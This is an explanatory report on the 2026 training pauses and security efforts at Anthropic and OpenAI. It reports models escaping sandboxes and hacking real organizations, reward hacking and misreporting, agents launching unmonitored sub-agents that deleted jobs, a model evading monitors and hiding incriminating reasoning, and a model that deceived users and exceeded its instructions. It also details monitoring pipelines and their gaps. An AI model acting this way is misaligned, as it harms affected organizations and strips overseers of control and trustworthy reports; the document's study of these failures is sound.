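Staff then found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On April 7 Anthropic said it would not release the model generally. Instead, 11 outside organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use it for defensive security work under a program called Project Glasswing. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered participants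 up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic's stated reason for restricting Claude Mythos was misuse. It wrote that the abilities that made the model useful to defenders could also "accelerate offensive exploitation" if everyone had them. Before releasing it more widely, Anthropic said it needed safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to try new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model, which would pose less risk. Anthropic did not mention theft of the model's weights when it explained the restriction.

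The way Anthropic supplied the model fits that explanation. Participants could use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic had restricted the model mainly to protect its weights, it would probably have kept them in as few places as possible.

Anthropic noted in the system card that its safety framework did not require the restriction. The framework sets thresholds for some dangers but not for hacking, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report on ai.rud.is. Waiting was therefore Anthropic's own choice, made two months before the US government took action against the company's models.

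Some press coverage gave a different reason for the restriction. The Next Web, in the headline of *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026), blamed a containment failure during testing. The failure happened, but Anthropic attributed the restriction "largely" to the model's hacking ability. Anthropic also kept using Mythos Preview heavily inside the company as an autonomous agent, according to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Its staff's agents work close to its most sensitive systems, so if Anthropic had mainly feared another escape, it would have had at least as much reason to restrict internal use.

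Outsiders disagreed about whether the restriction was worthwhile. The software developer Simon Willison accepted it in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Fortune reported that other researchers thought smaller, openly available models could already do much of the same work, citing a study by the security firm AISLE of several flaws Anthropic had publicized. If they were right, the restriction gave defenders less time than Anthropic hoped. Amodei also did not expect it to work for long, because other companies would build similar models.

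### Unauthorized access

On April 21, according to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that a small group on a private Discord channel had been using Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement, despite the restriction. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group had used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. A source told Bloomberg that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

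This may be the same incident as the contractors' misuse of a key to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic confirmed in August. Both involved a vendor, and Bloomberg's report came exactly two weeks after the announcement, while the contractors had access for about two weeks. But the accounts of how people got in differ. The group Bloomberg described found the model with the help of information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company, as Fortune (2026) also reported, whereas the contractors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether the two are connected.

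Either way, the access is evidence that Anthropic could not fully enforce its list of approved users while outside firms had their own routes to the model. There is no sign that anyone copied the model's weights.

### The security effort

In early April, Anthropic's security team directed the whole company toward "a single goal of hardening our defenses", which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic first described this effort publicly on August 31, almost five months after it began. The unauthorized access had barely begun when the effort started, which suggests that the effort was not a response to it.

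Anthropic had concluded that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that ordinary access controls and monitoring could not handle. The company was also adding infrastructure so quickly that a security team of fixed size would fall behind.

Only the point about well-resourced attackers mainly concerns outsiders who might steal the model. But the agents also made the weights harder to protect, because each needs access to company systems. On April 7 Anthropic acknowledged that it occasionally gave Mythos Preview "relatively sensitive internal access", which made sensitive data more likely to leak.

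The August Risk Report describes an incident that illustrates the monitoring problem. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran outside Anthropic's monitoring, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff discovered the deletion because the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, though its monitoring still does not cover all use of sensitive clusters.

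Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work. Most had done so by early summer. Anthropic has not published the criteria or said how many researchers it moved.

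The measures that came out of the effort make it harder to steal the weights, and most of them also help contain AI agents.

| Measure | How it hinders a thief |
|---|---|
| Fewer human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data | Leaves fewer accounts worth hijacking |
| Computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default | Leaves fewer places to send a copy |
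| Internal services verify each other's identity before communicating | Makes it harder to pose as a trusted service after breaking into the network |
| Old configurations and shared internal services retired | Removes weak points that staff may have forgotten |
| Tighter isolation of the environments in which programs run | Makes it harder to move from one hijacked program to the rest of the system |
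| Closer observation of individual machines | Gives staff a better chance of noticing a theft while it is happening |

An account with standing access can reach a system at any time without a new request, so having fewer of them lowers the risk of a break-in. Suppose an attacker has an independent 1% chance of taking over each account in a year. The chance of taking over at least one is then 87% with 200 accounts and 18% with 20. Anthropic has not said how many accounts it started with or how many it removed.

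The block on outbound traffic controls where data can go, which complements the speed limit Anthropic introduced for Claude Opus 4. A machine in the cluster can send data only where Anthropic has made an exception, so a thief must find or create an exception before the speed limit matters.

### Did Anthropic slow down to protect its weights?

Anthropic delayed new products and took researchers away from training, citing well-resourced attackers' interest in Mythos as one reason. In its August account, it counted such steps as pacing within a company, its term for decisions that put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

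It is less clear whether Anthropic slowed training. It did not announce a halt, and the effect of moving researchers depends on how many moved and for how long. On June 9, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, it launched a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5. By mid-July it had also trained the somewhat stronger Model 2, which it described to Axios as one of many exploratory models it trains and evaluates as part of its standard research. These models make a long halt unlikely, though a slowdown could still have delayed them.

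There is a good argument for improving security without stopping training. Mythos Preview's weights already existed, and a pause would not have made them harder to steal. The engineers who removed unnecessary access did not need a pause to do so. However, by continuing to train, Anthropic produced more valuable weights while it was still trying to catch up on security. A pause could have stopped the danger from growing until the teams met their criteria.

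The results were also limited. In August, Anthropic acknowledged gaps against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. It had named the same gaps on April 7, when it wrote that closing them required investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". It also named the same ten main security controls in August as in April, though the list was never complete and the effort may have made each control stronger. Anthropic had started the work partly because of well-resourced attackers, but by the time most teams had returned to their usual work, it still could not claim to stop the most capable attackers.

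All of this comes from Anthropic's own account, which it published after its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, when it had an obvious interest in showing that it took security seriously. But Anthropic also made the unflattering admission that the spring effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, and that the incidents happened there.

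### The rollback and the freeze

Anthropic interrupted reinforcement learning (RL) twice in the same months, both times because of problems with what its models were learning. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's RL training after finding signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without properly doing the task. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to weights saved before the model learned these habits, changed the tasks, and resumed training.

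The problem in April was larger. RL takes place in environments, each made up of a task, the tools for doing it and a way to score the result. Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them, and automated reviewers were flagging more issues than people could resolve.

Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic traced the error to several misconfigurations in its training software.

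Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. Teams tested and repaired the environments they had built, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before Anthropic used it in another run. The company found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could game. Some faulty environments still got through afterward, in part because human reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings. Anthropic described a freeze on changes and did not say that RL runs stopped.

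Better training tasks may help with containment, although neither interruption was about theft. Anthropic later trained a model on 80 real environments that its models had gamed or that reviewers had found could be gamed. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several public Claude models. The experiment exaggerates the danger of ordinary training, because Anthropic chose only faulty environments. It still suggests that a month spent repairing tasks could make a model less likely to try to escape, while the security effort made it harder for a model to succeed.

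### What had changed by June

Anthropic first released a Mythos-class model to the public on June 9, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. The version for everyone, Claude Fable 5, had extra safeguards. Vetted partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which had the same weights but lacked some of those safeguards. Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available.

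Fable 5's new classifiers screen for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities and work on building frontier AI. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude's chatbot would pass cybersecurity and biology questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two new models reports that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in hacking tests. After internal and outside testing, Anthropic concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

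Anthropic now judged that it had the safeguards it had been waiting for. Anthropic (2026) reported no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos in its September review of abuse cases from December 2025 through August 2026. This is encouraging, but the review covers only the abuse that Anthropic noticed.

Anthropic also tried to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Customers see a summary of Fable 5's reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases much of the text that Fable 5 writes between uses of its tools. When Anthropic trained other models on the resulting transcripts, these defenses clearly reduced the models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. The company said the defenses were "not yet highly robust" against attempts to get around them.

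None of these safeguards protects the weights. A thief who copied Fable 5 would get the same weights as Mythos 5, without the filters that had made a public release acceptable to Anthropic. In August the company acknowledged that distillation defenses and stricter checks on customers make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. It also expected theft to become harder to prevent as it added computing capacity from suppliers with uneven security.

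## Why did OpenAI pause training in August and September 2026?

OpenAI paused some of its training because its models had reached computer systems that were off limits, and because it wanted stronger protections before developing models that were better at hacking. After two of its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused part of its reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It paused again in late September, after another model got onto the internet from a closed research environment. Three days after announcing the second pause, it cancelled a model due out in October because of how the model behaved in tests. OpenAI chose all these delays, mainly to improve containment. It also strengthened the protection of its model weights, but it never gave theft as a reason for pausing.

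### A pause on internal use

OpenAI's first known pause of 2026 affected a research model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited use inside the company, it sometimes worked around restrictions that earlier models had accepted, and OpenAI suspended access. The company disclosed this on July 20 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The suspension applied only to that model, and OpenAI did not announce a halt to training.

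Before letting staff use the model again, OpenAI turned its failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and it added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause a session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

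This was a modest test, because OpenAI built it from failures it already knew about, and a model does not always misbehave the same way twice. But the company restored only limited access, and by July 20 it had seen no serious breach in several weeks of use. It has not said when the pause began, so its length is unknown.

### Two weeks without some training

The next day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

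OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code and then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on "our latest models intended for deployment". During that time, its staff attacked its research environments to find weaknesses, strengthened the environments, and extended monitoring to more of the training.

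OpenAI did not announce a pause in pretraining. Limiting the pause this way made sense for containment, because models do not use tools during pretraining. Other research and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI disclosed the pause on August 18, after it had ended, and has not published the exact dates. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places it in July, while Nolan (2026) places it in August. Both could be right if the pause ran from late July into August.

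Forlini calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. It was the first such pause in training, as far as is publicly known, but OpenAI had already suspended internal use of the long-running model.

### The warning about Astra

On August 6, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that it could attack well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI announced this the next day and paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet a stricter set of security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also expand its testing before any release.

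Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra jobs were still paused. OpenAI had to move each one to a more isolated environment before resuming it, and started with research on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended).

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, although its framework calls for halting development once a model reaches Critical until the company has specified protections. On August 7 it said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and it listed new controls in the same post. When it formally rated Astra Critical on September 1, it already considered the safeguards good enough for a launch. Acting before the rating was confirmed was more cautious than waiting, and it also meant that OpenAI never had to apply its rule in full. There is still no example of the company halting all development of a Critical model.

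### The largest run

OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for more than two weeks. On August 18 it said it would first do smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the models behaved, check that its safeguards worked, and gather more evidence of alignment. It did not say how much evidence would be enough.

OpenAI restarted the run on August 28, after introducing new safety and security requirements. If the hold began soon after July 21, it lasted about five weeks. The run was for a future version of Astra, so the hold did not directly delay the first version. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

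The new requirements included a monitoring system with several stages. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to larger AI systems, which examine the model's written reasoning and everything it has done so far. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. A model could therefore continue a serious breach for about an hour even if the system worked as planned, although staff may stop it much sooner.

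Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now requires the new system for all RL training and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

### How late was Astra?

OpenAI released the first version, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI reserved the model's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend access later to more people working on defense.

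The delay to Astra's launch was most plausibly a few weeks, but any figure is an estimate because OpenAI had not published an earlier launch date. Astra launched 27 days after the August 7 warning. OpenAI's evaluations of the model were still preliminary at the time of the warning, and the company would hardly have launched it that day, so the warning alone probably delayed the launch by less than four weeks. The two-week RL pause had also interrupted some of Astra's training. The launch came 44 days after the disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, so a total delay of more than about six weeks is unlikely.

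OpenAI used the time to work on misuse as well as containment. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the models' hacking safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. OpenAI also monitors Astra for unauthorized actions when customers use it with tools, and the monitor can stop a task.

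OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the July break-in. It simulated the evaluation that had led to it and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence of progress on the failure OpenAI had just studied, but weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

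OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had not seen it do this without being told to, but the new model was still harder to monitor than the old one, and OpenAI had made monitoring a condition of resuming work.

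### The September stop

On September 20, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from an environment that should have kept it offline. The new monitoring appears to have worked well. *Beijing Business Today* (2026), citing OpenAI's account, reports that the system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. By contrast, Forlini reported that before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had cooperated for months in a way staff did not know about.

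OpenAI announced the pause on September 25. It suspended training and evaluation of its latest models, along with any other internal use of them that involved tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers continued as usual.

Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), published a month after Condon's report, gives the September 20 incident as the reason for the stop. That explanation fits better than Condon's, because a weakness in the training environment was a reason to stop training immediately. Condon's report connects the stop with several incidents from the summer in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. The connection was reasonable, since OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing those incidents a few hours before it announced the stop.

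OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. It removed internet access from the training of its most advanced models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws OpenAI had not known about, and the company fixed them. One flaw was in a data compression tool that many other companies use, so the exercise also helped people outside OpenAI.

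OpenAI resumed training on October 1, six days after the announcement. If it stopped on the day of the incident, the pause lasted 11 days. The public learned of the restart on October 23. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that employees also regained access to the most advanced models.

OpenAI abandoned the run in which the incident occurred. According to *Beijing Business Today*, it planned to start a new one with more alignment training; the old run had already penalized models for this kind of escape, but evidently not enough to prevent it. OpenAI has not said whether the abandoned run was the large one it had restarted on August 28.

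### The cancelled model

On September 28, while training was still on hold, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception. It would also do more than users had asked for without checking with them first.

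*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help. This may have made its faults more serious, because a user who leaves a model to work alone is less likely to notice when it lies or exceeds its instructions.

OpenAI would have had to change the model's behavior to fix this problem, because stronger filters or better-protected weights would not have solved it. It decided not to launch this version at all. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe inside OpenAI as well as when a model reached users. Cancelling the launch did not by itself prevent employees from using the model, but the wider stop limited their use of it until October 1.

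### What kind of delays were these?

OpenAI made each decision itself, under its own framework. Lawmakers and experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, but there is no public sign that a government ordered any of these stops. The table covers the other four questions for identifying a security delay.

| What OpenAI held back | Under way or due? | Stated reason | Kind of security | How long |
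|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff access to the long-running model | Under way | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed | Containment | Unknown, over before July 20 |
| RL on the latest models intended for release | Under way | Stronger research environments and monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in | Containment | Two weeks |
| The largest planned RL run | Due | More evidence of alignment and of working safeguards | Containment | Over two weeks, until August 28 |
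| Parts of Astra's development and its release | Both | Possible Critical hacking ability | Containment and misuse safeguards | Probably a few weeks |
| Training, evaluation and internal use of the latest models | Under way | Unauthorized internet access | Containment | 6 to 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Due in October | Deception and exceeding its instructions | Closest to containment | Cancelled |

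Alignment does not clearly belong to any of the three kinds of security. OpenAI worked on both alignment and containment before resuming training because neither was reliable enough on its own. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was almost entirely alignment.

### The part played by weight protection

OpenAI's August 7 statement is the best evidence that the risk of theft played any part in its decisions. It lists "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among the stricter controls for more capable models, along with isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, closer monitoring, and sandboxes for running code. In the next item, OpenAI says it is pausing Astra work that does not yet meet these requirements.

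Together, the two items suggest that OpenAI may have stopped some Astra work because the weights were not well enough protected, but it has not said that it did. A job might equally have failed the requirements because it was connected to the internet or because nobody was monitoring it.

After that, OpenAI's explanations barely mention protecting the model's weights. On August 18 it described three groups of safeguards in detail, and the security measures among them limit what AI systems can reach. On September 1 it named two ways Astra could cause severe harm: people could misuse it, or it could take unauthorized actions itself. Misuse could include use by someone who stole the weights, but OpenAI had spent August improving refusals and filters, which do little against theft. Its September 3 overview mentions checkpoint encryption only in a list of steps for securing its internal work.

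Some of the containment measures also make stealing the model weights harder. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access. It also designed its network so that breaking into one job would not be enough to reach the internet. A thief trying to send a copy of the weights out of the company would face the same barriers as a model trying to get out. OpenAI may therefore have improved its weight security considerably during the pauses, although it did not pause for that reason.

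### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had taken substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It has not given a total figure. Experts told Fortune in early August that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than a fifth of the reported cost of training GPT-4 several years earlier. But the estimate covers only computing for the investigation, not engineers' time or the research that OpenAI could not do.

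Monitoring continues to use computing power after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, where inference means running a model to produce text and actions. The percentage varies a lot between jobs. It is smaller when measured against a whole training run, because RL also uses computing power to adjust the weights. If a run spent 60% of its computing power on inference and 40% on adjusting the weights, monitoring all the inference would add 12% to the total.

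OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also slow or stop customers' legitimate work by mistake, including long tasks that have nothing to do with hacking. ChatGPT users can review a paused action and continue, but for developers who use the model through their own software, the task stops.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra may have been the most expensive of these decisions, since OpenAI had already done much of the work and gave up a launch that was only weeks away. The company still had other new models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September, and it launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same week it announced the second stop.

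### Short, partial and self-judged

Critics can fairly call the pauses short, since the two general stops lasted 20 to 25 days in total, or about 6% of a year. They were also partial, because OpenAI continued much of its research and kept releasing products. A short pause can be long enough to fix a known weakness, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model has bad intentions that nobody has thought to test for.

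The evidence on whether the repairs worked is mixed. Another model got onto the internet 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new requirements, so the August work had left at least one gap. But OpenAI noticed within minutes and considered the incident less severe than the one in July. Condon reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still called the Hugging Face break-in the most severe event the company had seen.

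Outsiders could not judge whether OpenAI was right to resume. The company itself decided when it was "confident", and it announced both restarts only after they had happened. Forlini wrote in August that it was hard to say whether the new measures were adequate, because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the break-in. The news site AInauten welcomed the idea of tying the pace of development to safeguards, but called it "a voluntary promise" as long as nobody outside the company reviewed it.

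Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, made a different criticism. He told Fortune that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring", meaning that OpenAI should already have been doing it. On this view, OpenAI spent part of the August pause catching up on basic work. OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its highest-risk work closely. That is a weak defense, because the work it had considered less risky included the evaluation that led to the break-in.

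In October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed that they had found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot review of some of OpenAI's safeguards earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that the evaluators had not verified this.

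OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look careful. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings. OpenAI announced its first pause in the same week that Anthropic was arguing that it did not need one, though Anthropic soon disclosed a pause of its own. Investors might like a company that stops when something goes wrong, but they might dislike one whose models keep getting out. Advertising is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the announcements were embarrassing and giving up a major product launch would be an expensive way to improve the company's image.

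OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted AI companies and governments to find ways to coordinate the pace of development. A company that pauses alone has a reason to keep the pause short. When OpenAI announced the September stop, it said it would probably have to "hit pause" again as its models improved and new problems emerged.

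## What did Anthropic and other developers pause after the incidents of summer 2026?

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. It wanted better containment because its own models had broken into real organizations during tests. By early September, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only leading developers known to have paused training, although Google and Meta had also had incidents. In November, Anthropic announced a different kind of delay, partly to protect its model weights.

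### The incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have had internet access. Anthropic found suspicious runs on the first day and stopped all cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack. A day later it had identified three incidents, each involving a different model and organization. In the most serious one, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

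All three incidents happened in test environments run by the security firm Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the model did not have to escape the test environment to get online.

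Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, from January, which the company's first search had missed and which it found while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The January break-in was the earliest known. It happened about six months before Anthropic stopped the tests, and the company discovered it only after a rival's disclosure had prompted it to search.

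### What stopped, and the conditions for restarting

On August 31, Anthropic said it had stopped outside organizations from running cyber evaluations on its unreleased models and had briefly paused its own cyber evaluations. Both had resumed by then, so neither pause lasted more than 39 days.

Anthropic asked every outside organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept new rules. By default, cyber evaluations must run in a closed environment with no internet access, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape the environment under close supervision. They should check that the exercise has a solution, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. The instructions must state what the model may and may not touch. A monitor must watch the test as it happens and end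 it if the model goes too far.

For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest cyber tests into more strongly isolated environments. It reviewed recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software to reach outside systems. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

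The RL pause covered "higher-risk" environments for unreleased models. Anthropic needed a modified classifier for these, because a model that loses rewards whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor. Most RL had resumed by August 31. Some environments still needed human review, and others needed an updated classifier. Anthropic gave no date for restarting them.

These conditions are reasonable for the failure Anthropic had found, since the tests had relied on a single barrier and the company had added several more. But Anthropic itself decided when it had met them, and it restarted before METR had carried out the planned independent review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses at the two companies "a good first step" but said that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing (Nolan, 2026,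 *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

### Was Anthropic's own security to blame?

Anthropic said its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor" to the incidents it reported on July 30. The models had used an open connection in another company's environment, and the machines they ran on had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. Better protection of Claude's weights would not have prevented any of the three break-ins.

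This is true of the company's own network, but Anthropic wrote in the same post that the incidents reflected "a failure of operational security". It had tested models without their usual cyber safeguards in an environment it had not properly checked, and had not monitored the tests as they ran. In July it had acknowledged that both companies could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

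Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents during August. On July 30 it considered them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment problem. A month later it named two alignment problems as causes, along with the security failure. Its models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The second explanation is a stronger reason to pause RL, because a company can close an open connection without changing how it trains its models.

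### "No pause required"

On August 14, between the incidents and the August 31 announcement, Anthropic published its Risk Report. According to Axios's summary, the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios contrasted this with OpenAI, which announced a pause four days later.

The two statements do not strictly conflict. Anthropic's August 14 position depended on safeguards being in place, and the environments it had paused did not yet have them. Anthropic could also pause some of a model's training environments while continuing other work on the model. Axios reported that Anthropic wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, which fits this reading.

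Even so, the August 14 statement was misleading. Anthropic had already disclosed that it had stopped its cyber evaluations, but it did not announce the RL pause until August 31. That pause had lasted several weeks by then, so it was almost certainly under way when the company said it did not need one. According to Axios, Anthropic also argued that its guardrails prevented the behavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. That argument is harder to defend, because Anthropic was pausing some of the same kind of training after similar behavior.

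### Anthropic's pauses beside OpenAI's

OpenAI paused twice, and its September stop was much broader than anything Anthropic disclosed that summer.

| | Anthropic, July and August | OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | RL on the latest models intended for release; the largest planned run | All training of the latest models |
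| How long | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Two weeks; more than two weeks for the largest run | 6 to 11 days |
| Testing | Outside cyber evaluations for up to 39 days, internal ones briefly | Work with tools that might reach the internet, restarted job by job | All evaluation of the latest models |
| When the public learned of the training pause | August 31, after most RL had resumed | August 18, after the two-week pause had ended | September 25, during the pause |

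Anthropic's pause may have lasted longer than either of OpenAI's general stops, but it is impossible to tell which company gave up more training because Anthropic did not say how many environments it considered higher-risk or how much of its RL used them. Its statement that "the majority of RL has resumed" suggests that the pause affected more than a few experiments. Nolan's description of a pause in "training of unreleased models" is too broad, since Anthropic did not report stopping pretraining or its lower-risk RL.

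Anthropic first paused on the day it found suspicious test runs. That makes the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* a poor explanation for that pause, although some people in the industry credited the letter for the companies' pauses. In it, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. The letter may have encouraged the companies to publicize what they had done.

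### The delay announced in November

On November 30 Amodei described three later delays. The longest delayed pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation, which was that Anthropic mainly wanted the time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Although it also supported his case for slower AI progress, it is a clearer case of delaying for weight security than Anthropic's spring security effort, because weight security was one of its two main stated purposes.

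The other two delays concerned finished models. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough, and had limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on both, but describes the separate six-week training delay as a delay to a model's release. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes it correctly. Anthropic may extend the training delay if Amodei is not satisfied with its progress by January.

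In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, the reader Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out, because they do not know when the next run would otherwise have started. Another reader replied that faking such a public statement would be risky, since an employee might expose it. That risk makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the pause, but it does not show how much the delay set the company back.

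### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

These four companies published safety frameworks in 2025. All four mention protecting model weights, but none promises as directly as Anthropic once did to stop training when that protection is inadequate.

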